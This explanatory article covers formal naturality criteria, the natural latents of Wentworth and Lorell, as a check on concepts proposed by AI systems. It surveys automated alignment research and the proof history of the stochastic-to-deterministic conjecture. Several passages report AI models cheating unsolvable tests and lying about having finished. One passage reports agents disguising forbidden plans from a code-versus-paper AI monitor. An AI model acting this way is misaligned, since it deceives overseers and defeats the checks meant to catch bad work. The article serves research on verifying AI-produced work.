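# Formal Tests of Abstraction as a Check on Concepts Proposed by AI Systems

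## Why would anyone need to check a concept without understanding it?

A formal test of abstraction is a mathematical condition that separates good concepts from arbitrary ones. A person applies it to a set of measurable variables and a proposed concept that summarizes them, and the result is a pass, a fail, or a number for how close the concept comes to passing. Much of the interest in these tests comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. AI systems already do some alignment work, and they may come to propose new concepts in the field faster than people can learn them. One hope is that a person could use a formal test to check a concept before understanding it, or without ever understanding it.

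### Claims, proofs and concepts

A claim, such as "This model lies to its users more often after the new training," is true or false, and an experiment can provide evidence for or against it. A proof is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a claim. A reader can check each step without knowing why the theorem matters or how anyone thought of it. A computer can check the proof too. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program accepts or rejects every line. So people already have one good way to trust mathematics that they do not understand.

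Concepts have no such checker, because they enter research through definitions, and a definition is neither true nor false. Suppose someone calls a language model *candid* when more than half of its answers contain the word "honestly". The definition is consistent, and anyone can compute whether a model meets it. A mathematician could prove theorems about candid models that a proof assistant would accept. But the name is wrong, so someone who reads only the theorem "every model trained by this method is candid" will believe something false. Or suppose someone calls a model *Tuesday-started* when its training began on a Tuesday. The name fits, but the concept is useless because nothing else about a model depends on it.

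A proof checker verifies that a theorem follows from a definition, but it does not check whether the definition captures the right concern. Current AI systems cannot yet replace human judgement on that question either, according to the alignment researcher David Demitri Africa, though they can help brainstorm formalizations.

### Latent variables, bits and natural abstractions

One example covers the little probability theory that the candidate tests need. A bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads nine times in ten, and the other once in ten. Someone draws a coin and tosses it twice. The tosses, written X1 and X2, are the observables, which are the variables a person can measure. The kind of coin, written Λ, is a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which explains the tosses.

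While the kind of coin is unknown, each toss carries information about the other. A head on the first toss raises the probability of a head on the second from 50% to 82%. Once someone knows the kind, the first toss has nothing to add. A heads-heavy coin lands heads on the second toss with probability 90%, whatever the first toss did. This is conditional independence, and in symbols it reads

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

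Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of the heads-heavy coin has 0.47 bits, since its result is easier to guess. Entropy can also measure the uncertainty that remains after an observation. The kind of coin starts with 1 bit of entropy, and seeing a single toss reduces that to 0.47 bits. Bits also measure how much information two variables share. The two tosses share 0.32 bits while the kind of coin is unknown and none once it is known. No condition holds perfectly on real data, but a researcher can report the size of the failure, such as a thousandth of a bit that two observables still share once the latent is known.

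The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that a small summary of a thing contains most of the information about it that matters far away. If it is true, very different minds, human or artificial, would settle on roughly the same summaries when they learn to predict the same world, and would use those summaries as their concepts.

If the hypothesis is right, whether a proposed concept is one of these shared summaries is a fact about the world, and mathematics might detect it. A formal condition meant to do so is called a naturality criterion. It should pick out concepts that reflect the world rather than one mind's way of describing it. The leading candidate is the natural latent, from Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell. A natural latent is an unobserved variable that makes the observables independent of one another once its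 value is known, and that can be determined from any one observable alone.

### Research that people can test and research that they can only discuss

The need for such a criterion depends on how much alignment research people can check by other means. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work by a number, such as how well a model predicts text or how often it gives in to flattery. What he calls normal science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was useful or a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, but new experiments keep correcting the answers, and people can settle the mathematics with formal methods. In the remaining category, conceptual research, people can think and argue but cannot then observe whether they were right. His standard examples are philosophy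 and futurism, where he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement pretty weak.

Whether research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how it can be evaluated, regardless of how hard the thinking was. Relativity was a giant conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because predictions and mathematics could test it. More surprisingly, his examples of conceptual research in alignment include attempts to formalize agency, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and what it means to defend a model against hidden backdoors. A referee can check the theorems in such work, but it is still conceptual, presumably because no theorem shows that the work formalized the right thing. So the *candid* problem arises in real research by careful people.

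Carlsmith concludes from this division that people should first automate the research that experiments and formal methods can check, then use much of that automated labour to find better ways to check the rest. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties can use the system to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed the mistakes catch them with AI help. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers does not require major conceptual advances. But he assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence will require a lot more conceptual research, and that people will need AI systems to do it.

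Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A person can assess a string theory textbook by following the physics, or by looking at who wrote and reviewed it. A naturality criterion is a way of judging the output. It is most appealing when judging the process provides little assurance, as when someone receives a strange concept from an AI system without knowing its motives or the errors it tends to make.

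It is harder in AI safety than in other fields to judge whether the field's assumptions and threat models are valid, and this is where a bad concept does its damage. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* grants that difference, but argues that researchers in every field struggle to say which work is valuable. Neuroscience, for example, is often said to be rich in data and poor in theory. A company that trains a model to do medical research cannot wait for a clinical trial before each update to the model's weights. The essay makes a fair point about incentives, which is that AI companies will have to find ways to train models to do research without a clean measure of success. It expects alignment to benefit from this work.

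A year and a half after Carlsmith, Cotton-Barratt (2026) describes the same difficulty in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He divides the field into experiments, conceptual research and the direct work of making particular systems more aligned. He considers conceptual research harder to automate than experiments because it gives no verifiable signal of progress. He also counts the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual research, which makes the category much larger than its name suggests. For example, every experiment that reports a drop in "deception" depends on an earlier decision about what counts as deception.

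### Errors that reviewers do not catch

Carlsmith worries that people may be unable to tell good conceptual work from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, add that people may wrongly believe they can. The four authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ask what goes wrong when the AI systems are not deliberately sabotaging the work.

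Tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as coding an experiment or proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to supervise, since anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus even if nobody can write down the rule. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, on no good evidence. Later experiments exposed that mistake, but in alignment, an over-optimistic verdict could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

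Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in AI-written research will be harder to catch than errors in human research:

- Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that survive are mostly the kind that human reviewers miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so give the test away to the model under test.
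- Copies of one model share weights, training and data, so their conclusions tend to be wrong together.
- There will be far more research to read, with more hidden dependencies between one result and another.
- A solution for superintelligent systems may rest on arguments that people are unable to follow, for example because the arguments use concepts alien to human ones.

These reasons are all arguments, and the cited measurements concern simpler misbehaviour. On coding tasks that have no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Those figures support the premise that systems will pass off bad work as good, but they do not measure how often reviewers would miss a bad concept.

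The authors' forecast is a sketch without dates. Early on, people set the targets and write the overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not covertly pursuing an objective of its own. Later, AI agents invent research paradigms and metrics and write more and more of the assessments themselves. These read like human assessments at first, but then "increasingly drift towards using concepts and structures that are unfamiliar to humans". By that stage, people act much like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. If an agent invented a flawed metric, the flaw would spread into all later research that optimizes against that metric.

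A member of that funding body might receive such an assessment after a program has verified its proofs and other teams have repeated its experiments. The argument depends throughout on a quantity that has no ordinary name. She cannot tell whether the quantity is closer to honesty or to *candid*, and the proofs and repeated experiments won't settle the question.

### What automated researchers could do in 2026

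That scene still seems some way off, because in the summer of 2026 automated researchers did well when people told them what to measure but badly otherwise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, ten alignment failures to work on, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score on three to five benchmarks, and started again, for up to 48 hours. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea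 of their own. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

The comparison favors the agents, as the paper acknowledges, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. More importantly, the agents never had to decide what deception is, because people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. The experimenters also defined sycophancy as giving way to a user's stated belief. The agents' ideas stayed close to familiar ones. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique.

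The study also shows the checking problem on a small scale. The agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to write a short paper on its method before it saw any result, and an AI monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. This check works when a proposal consists of known parts, such as a loss function and a dataset, that the paper can describe in existing words. Even so, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, and in eight of those the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan with a harmless description.

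Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and they note that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure has no benchmark. Their title reflects this limit with the word "well-characterized", which is missing from the title of Anthropic's own notice of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

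*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research that had no built-in score. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, was given the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

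The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken GPU environments without help, but their judgement was poor. They proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. When AI reviewers found fundamental faults in the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Some of these faults concerned concepts. In a paper on the personality traits that language models display, the human reviewer thought the traits looked hand-picked and called one of the measures "weak and potentially circular". The agent had raised nearly the same complaint in its own final review, where it questioned how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. It submitted the paper without resolving whether the measure deserved its name.

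Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions. But the papers were far from borderline, and a further run on one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures. It is unclear how long the weakness will last, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #193* quoted a warning from Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The flood of unfamiliar concepts is therefore still a forecast, and the experiments as of the end of 2026 show AI systems working almost entirely with concepts that people gave them.

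### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that current AI systems search within a vocabulary, a space of allowed answers and a standard of success that somebody else has fixed. They would not attribute this limitation to a temporary weakness of particular models. Two gaps separate such systems from open-ended invention.

The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing and keeping new basic concepts, as people once did with number, entropy and gene, instead of recombining old ones. Cao and Yang try to say precisely when a new concept earns its place. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to a task f that a system can find within a given search budget, and let it be infinite when the system finds none. Let L′(f) be the same length after the system has added a concept π to its language, and let L(π) be the cost of defining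 π. The concept is *generative* for a family of tasks when

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

and when, in addition, some tasks that had no solution within the budget now have one. The two conditions fit together awkwardly. A single unsolved task makes the right-hand sum infinite, and the inequality then requires only that every task in the family has become solvable. Still, the idea is clear. A good concept repays the cost of its definition over many problems and brings new ones within reach. *Tuesdayish* repays nothing.

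The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes the judgment is just slow, as with a drug that needs years of trials. Cao and Yang think the deeper problem is that people may not even be able to express the tasks that would show a concept's worth until they have the concept, so the present evaluator cannot measure its full value. Entropy, for example, won acceptance through the theories and technologies it made possible, not through a high score on an older metric. They conclude that open-ended AI will need forms of evaluation that grow along with the concepts, and they know of no general AI system that clearly has them. Their paper contains no experiments and they describe their equations as schematic, but the historical point does not depend on the equations.

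This argument is awkward for the idea of a formal test. A naturality criterion is a fixed evaluator, which a person writes down before the concept arrives. If Cao and Yang are right, no fixed evaluator can certify that a new concept will prove fruitful. But their argument does not rule out a fixed test for the narrower question of whether a concept captures real structure in variables that people can measure today.

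### The proposal

When people judge a new concept, they usually settle several questions together: whether the definition is consistent, whether the concept picks out something in the world or merely reflects its inventor's habits, whether the name fits, and whether the concept helps with the problem at hand. The proposal is to use a formal criterion to answer one of these questions, whether the concept picks out something in the world. Nobody appears to have tried this yet on a new concept in alignment.

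An AI system would propose a concept by supplying a list of observables X1, X2 and so on, a latent variable Λ, and a rule that gives the probabilities of Λ's values in every case. The checker, a person or a procedure, would then calculate by how many bits Λ falls short of the naturality criterion over those observables. This shortfall is the approximation error, ε, and the concept passes if ε is below a limit that the checker set in advance. The checker has to understand the criterion and know what the observables measure, but does not have to understand Λ. People would still decide whether the observables were the right ones, what to call the concept and whether it is useful.

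## What do the natural latent conditions require, and what has been proved about them?

The checker's calculation has two parts because a natural latent must satisfy two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) define both in *Natural Latents* and argue that together they deserve the name "natural". They start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's well-known point that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still describe the world with different internal structures, so agreement about the data does not guarantee shared concepts. Yet concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when this convergence is guaranteed.

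### Two agents who predict the same things

Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model covers at least two observables, X1 and X2, and a latent variable of the agent's own, ΛA for Alice and ΛB for Bob. The agents agree on the observables:

P(X1, X2) under Alice's model = P(X1, X2) under Bob's model.

The agents may disagree about anything else, and their latents may look nothing alike, but they must divide what they see into X1 and X2 in the same way. X1 and X2 are easier to picture as separate in space or time, though the mathematics does not require this. Each agent's latent must also explain the whole connection between X1 and X2, as one would want from a model of how the data arise.

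Alice wants to be sure of translatability, which means that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of hers.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between two observables when they are independent given Λ, as the two tosses of a coin from the bag were once someone knew the kind of coin. If this holds only roughly, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the one that exact independence would give. That is the average number of bits someone loses by predicting with the second distribution when the first is true. For two observables, it equals the information they still share once someone knows Λ:

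ε_med = I(X1; X2 | Λ).

Redundancy holds when each observable alone determines the latent, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. The error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable:

H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε_red.

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is an example, to the extent that one can read it off any small patch of the bicycle.

The kind of coin fails redundancy badly, because a single toss leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. If each observable is instead a batch of ten tosses of the same coin, one batch leaves only about 0.003 bits, and the kind of coin becomes an excellent natural latent. So the verdict depends on how someone groups the measurements as well as on the concept. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large groups for this reason. Given 1,000 rolls of a die, they would treat the first 500 and the last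 500 as two observables, since their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows.

Some natural latents have no error at all. Suppose a dealer has two packs of cards and tosses a coin in secret. On heads she draws a random red card from each pack, and on tails a random black card from each. The two cards are X1 and X2. Here are the errors, in bits, for several latents that someone might use to explain the cards:

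| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by X1 | Uncertainty left by X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The suit of the first card | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first card itself | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| A constant, which never varies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The colour plus an unrelated coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the colour is a natural latent. If the dealer drew both cards from the same pack, the colour would still satisfy redundancy exactly, but mediation would fail by 0.057 bits, because the second card could not be the same as the first.

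### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is called "Mediator Determines Redund", where a "redund" is any variable that satisfies redundancy. If Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is a redund over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. The two variables may come from different agents, and neither has to be a natural latent.

Every mediator in the card game must contain the colour, because otherwise each card would still reveal the colour of the other when the mediator is known.

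Wentworth and Lorell prove the general result with diagrams. They begin with

X1 ← Λ → X2,

which means that X1 and X2 are connected only through Λ. Since X1 determines Λ′, they can attach a copy of Λ′ to X1 at no cost. They attach another copy to X2 for the same reason:

Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′.

The two copies of Λ′ are now independent given Λ. A variable can be independent of itself only if its value is already certain, so anyone who knows Λ also knows Λ′.

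When the conditions hold only approximately, each attachment adds its own error, and the total is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The diagrams are convenient but not essential. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the result and proves it in a few lines of standard information theory. For two observables, one such argument begins by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 would resolve and the part that would remain:

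H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1).

The remaining part is at most H(Λ′ | X1), because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. For the other part,

I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, and the second is at most H(Λ′ | X2). Adding the pieces gives the bound.

Three corollaries follow for a latent that is natural, and so both a mediator and a redund:

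- It is the smallest mediator. Any other mediator determines it, and so contains at least as much information. In the card game, the suit of the first card determines the colour, but the colour does not determine the suit.
- It is the largest redund. It determines every other variable that people could read from either observable alone.
- Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. They are isomorphic, meaning that they carry the same information under different labels. With approximate natural latents, a small amount of uncertainty may remain in each direction.

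The last corollary applies across agents because the definition of a natural latent does not refer to any particular mind. If two agents each find a natural latent over the same observables, they have found the same latent, even if they used different methods.

### The translatability theorem

If Alice's latent is natural, her guarantee follows. Her latent is then a redund and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines hers. This holds for every latent Bob could use under the assumptions, so Alice does not need to know which one he chose.

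The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent mediates between X1 and X2, and Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine hers whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob could use X1 itself, which trivially mediates because no uncertainty about X1 remains once it is known. X1 must therefore determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine her latent too. Her latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition as well as mediation, which makes it natural.

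So, under these assumptions, Alice has the guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. In the approximate version, if every possible Bob can recover her latent to within ε bits, then the Bobs who use X1 and X2 can too, so her redundancy error is at most ε.

The converse would fail without the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. A constant is a function of anything, so Bob can always translate it, but it usually explains nothing. The converse also requires that every possible Bob be able to translate Alice's latent, so a latent that fails redundancy may still translate perfectly for one particular Bob. In the card game, if Alice and Bob both use the suit of the first card, they understand each other even though their latent is not natural.

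The guarantee is also one-way, in that Bob's latent determines Alice's but may contain much more information. If Bob uses the exact identity of the first card, he can compute Alice's colour, but she cannot compute his card from the colour.

Bob's latent can mediate imperfectly, because the bound includes any mediation error. But the theorem assumes exact agreement on the observables, and in some cases small disagreements can break the guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell have another version, based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction with short computer programs, that avoids part of this problem. Exact agreement is a strong assumption for a human and an AI system, because the AI system might predict better. The theorem also requires the person to have a mediator for the observables, and someone who lacks the concept may not have one.

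### When a natural latent exists

Many sets of observables have no natural latent, or only a poor one. Wentworth and Lorell describe exactly when an exact one exists. Redundancy implies a deterministic constraint between the observables, meaning that some feature of X1 equals some feature of X2 with probability 1, or f1(X1) = f2(X2). Mediation then implies that the observables are independent given the value of that feature. Conversely, if two observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them, that value is a natural latent.

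One can see this in a table of probabilities, with a row for every value of X1 and a column for every value of X2. An exact natural latent exists when the nonzero entries fall into blocks that share no rows or columns, and X1 and X2 are independent within each block. The latent is the label of the block. The card game has two blocks, one for red and one for black. The two tosses of a coin from the bag have only one block, because all four combinations of heads and tails can occur. Within that block the tosses share 0.32 bits, so no exact natural latent exists. (If two observables are completely independent, the constant is a natural latent, though a useless one.)

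The interesting cases in practice satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, where the observables are the positions and velocities of the molecules in separate chunks of the gas. Redundancy holds approximately because a chunk that is small but still contains a great many molecules gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and all the chunks give nearly the same estimate. Mediation holds approximately because the molecules move chaotically, so once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant chunk. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition and do not calculate the errors.

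Observables can also be separate in time. Some systems quickly lose most of the information about their earlier state but keep part of it for a long time. For example, if a marble is rattling around inside one of two sealed boxes, its position within the box a minute from now is unpredictable, but it will still be in the same box. The identity of the box is therefore a natural latent between the marble's state now and its state in a minute.

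### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out the numbers for one example. Carol has a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the median shows only whether heads or tails came up more often. The observables X1 and X2 are the two batches of flips, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

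The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates with no error. The median of the first batch is approximately a redund. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second batch usually has the same median, except when the bias is close to one half. Averaged over all 1,001 × 1,001 possible pairs of head counts, the uncertainty about the first batch's median that remains after seeing the second batch is 0.058 bits.

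A rough calculation confirms this figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. If the true bias is within 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time, the median is about equally likely to be heads or tails, so it has about 1 bit of uncertainty. Otherwise it has almost none. The average is therefore about 0.06 bits.

The theorem now bounds how well the bias determines the median:

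H(median | bias) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The factor of 2 makes the bound looser than necessary here, because the first batch determines the median exactly and only the second contributes an error. Tracking the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits. A bound in bits also limits how often a guess can be wrong, because when H bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most H/2 of the time. So by the 0.12-bit bound, someone who knows the bias can guess the median with an error rate of at most 6%, and the actual rate is a little over 1%.

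This example illustrates the theorem, but the median is not a natural latent because it satisfies redundancy but badly fails mediation. Given that heads came up more often, the two batches still share about 3 bits of information, since a coin that lands heads 60% of the time behaves very differently from one that lands heads 95% of the time.

The bias, by contrast, mediates perfectly, but no finite number of flips determines all its digits. Wentworth and Lorell list the bias of a die among their intuitive examples of approximate natural latents. However, the bias at full precision cannot meet their definition, which requires H(Λ | Xj) ≤ ε. A rounded bias might meet it. Rounding makes the latent easier to determine from one batch, but it also leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained. Rounding a temperature involves the same tradeoff.

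### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker definition that the full bias can satisfy. They call a latent that meets it a stochastic natural latent. It must satisfy three conditions:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε,
I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε,
I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε.

The mediation condition is unchanged, but the redundancy condition is weaker. Once one observable is known, the other must add almost no information about Λ, though Λ may remain uncertain. A latent that satisfies the stricter definition, with H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) both small, is a deterministic natural latent. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one.

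Carol's bias is a passable stochastic natural latent but far from a deterministic one. After one batch, a second batch of the same size narrows her estimate by a factor of √2, which gives her about half a bit of information. The bias therefore has an error of about half a bit on each redundancy condition and none on mediation, compared with the almost 4 bits that the two batches share in total.

A serious drawback of the weaker definition is that a stochastic natural latent can contain any amount of unrelated noise. In the last row of the table, for example, the latent is the shared colour of the two cards plus an unrelated coin toss. It satisfies all three stochastic conditions exactly, because neither card carries information about the toss. But Bob cannot compute the toss from his own latent, so the translation guarantee fails. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* adopted the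 stricter definition and proved minimality, maximality and uniqueness for it.

The weaker definition, however, covers more cases and is easier to look for. In a dataset, one can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with an error not much larger. If they are right, researchers could search with the weaker definition and still get the guarantees of the strict one.

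The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. The probability table must then have the block form, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. The approximate case is much harder. On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They would accept a deterministic error of 2ε or 3ε, and wanted a bound that applied to errors of any size and shrank to zero with ε.

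### A proof that failed

Four months later, on 22 August, they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and closed the bounty. The proof had three main steps. They first replaced the latent with a resampled copy that satisfied one redundancy condition exactly. They then moved to a Pareto optimal latent, meaning that reducing any one of its errors would increase another. Finally, they merged any values of this latent that gave the same predictions about X1, and showed that the result was deterministic.

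One commenter suggested an example of what the proof would do. The temperature in a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples, but you can't infer the exact temperature from either. The merging step would probably leave a latent with two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest. Another commenter pointed out that this works only if goose pimples appear at nearly the same temperatures as the fog.

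The mistake was in the first step. It relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which considers a new variable Λ′ drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X2. By construction, X1 adds no information about Λ′ once X2 is known. The claim was that Λ′ also satisfies the other redundancy condition, with only slightly more error than Λ.

This claim is false. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who had originally planned to try for the bounty, found the mistake in October 2025 while trying to improve the proof's bound. The proof replaced the divergence between two distributions with a simpler approximation that holds only when their probabilities are nearly equal, but it did not show that they were. Harwood and Gillen found a distribution on which the new error was more than ten times the old one. With Lorell's help, they later found cases in which the ratio of new to old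 error grows without limit.

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples before but thought they were rounding errors. That was a reasonable explanation, because in these cases one outcome has almost all the probability and the failure comes from extremely rare events. Ruling it out required high-precision arithmetic. For a while, they thought it more than 80% likely that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw.

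One response was to measure the errors differently. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) proposed a version of the resampling result that replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed 1 bit, so rare events cannot make it arbitrarily large.

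Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen kept working on the original conjecture, and in January 2026 their *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported strong numerical evidence for it but no general proof. They searched for cases where the best deterministic latent had a much larger total error, summed over the three conditions, than the best stochastic one. The highest ratio they found was about 1.82. For two binary observables that are each 50–50, they had a nearly complete proof that the ratio goes no higher. Searches over observables with three values each found no higher ratio, though the optimizer often got stuck, and larger cases were even harder to search.

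They also found simple deterministic latents that are always available. A constant satisfies redundancy perfectly and has a mediation error of I(X1; X2). A copy of X1 mediates perfectly and has a redundancy error of H(X1 | X2), and for a copy of X2 that error is H(X2 | X1). So some deterministic latent always has a total error no larger than the smallest of these three numbers. Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that a stochastic latent could not do much better.

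A comment on their post showed that this plan could not work in general. Let X1 and X2 be strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is then a natural latent with no error. But if each half has k bits, the constant and both copies each have an error of k bits, and k can be arbitrarily large. Harwood and Gillen suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

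### The proof of August 2026

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a new proof that he had produced over about a month of work with AI language models, written in the proof assistant Lean. It covers any two observables with finitely many values. For every latent Λ there is a function Γ of the observables such that

I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C · [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1)],

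where C is the same constant for every distribution. So if the stochastic errors are small enough, a good deterministic natural latent must exist.

Lorell's value for C was 1,771, whereas the failed proof had seemed to give 9 and the bounty's target was something like 2 or 3. Other contributors have since reduced it to 698, with help from Anthropic's model Fable, and then to 96. A contributor has also reported that C must be at least 1.948, slightly above the worst ratio in the earlier searches.

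The size of the constant C matters a great deal in practice. Carol's bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, which is useless because a constant latent already has an error of less than 4 bits. With C = 2, the bound would be an informative 2 bits. With C = 96, the theorem improves on a constant latent for two observables that share 4 bits only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.04 bits.

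One stronger version of the theorem is false. The proven bound is on the sum of the three errors, so the deterministic latent may have a worse mediation error if its redundancy is better. One commenter wanted a version in which the mediation error could not increase at all and the redundancy error could grow by at most a constant factor. Another commenter posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. In it, X1 is a fair coin toss, X2 agrees with X1 90% of the time, and the latent reveals X1 with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly too high to qualify. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times that of the original. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of revealing X1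 approaches zero. The first commenter agreed that the stronger version was false. However, the counterexample no longer works if the mediation error may rise even slightly.

The proof has passed an unusually good check. Before Lorell's announcement, another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean by hand. With a little connecting code, Lorell's files also prove that version, and the researcher ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate attempts to fool Lean. This addresses the main risk with an AI-written formal proof, that the system proves a subtly different statement from the intended one. It also means that nobody has to trust the AI systems that helped write the proof.

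But people do not yet understand the proof. Lorell did not write it out in prose and said he had not gone through its internals very carefully. The proof also gives no practical method for constructing Γ. Lorell hopes a proof with a constant closer to the true value will be simpler and explain why the theorem holds. A further Lean proof, which a contributor produced mostly with GPT-5.6, extends the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number.

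### What never depended on the conjecture

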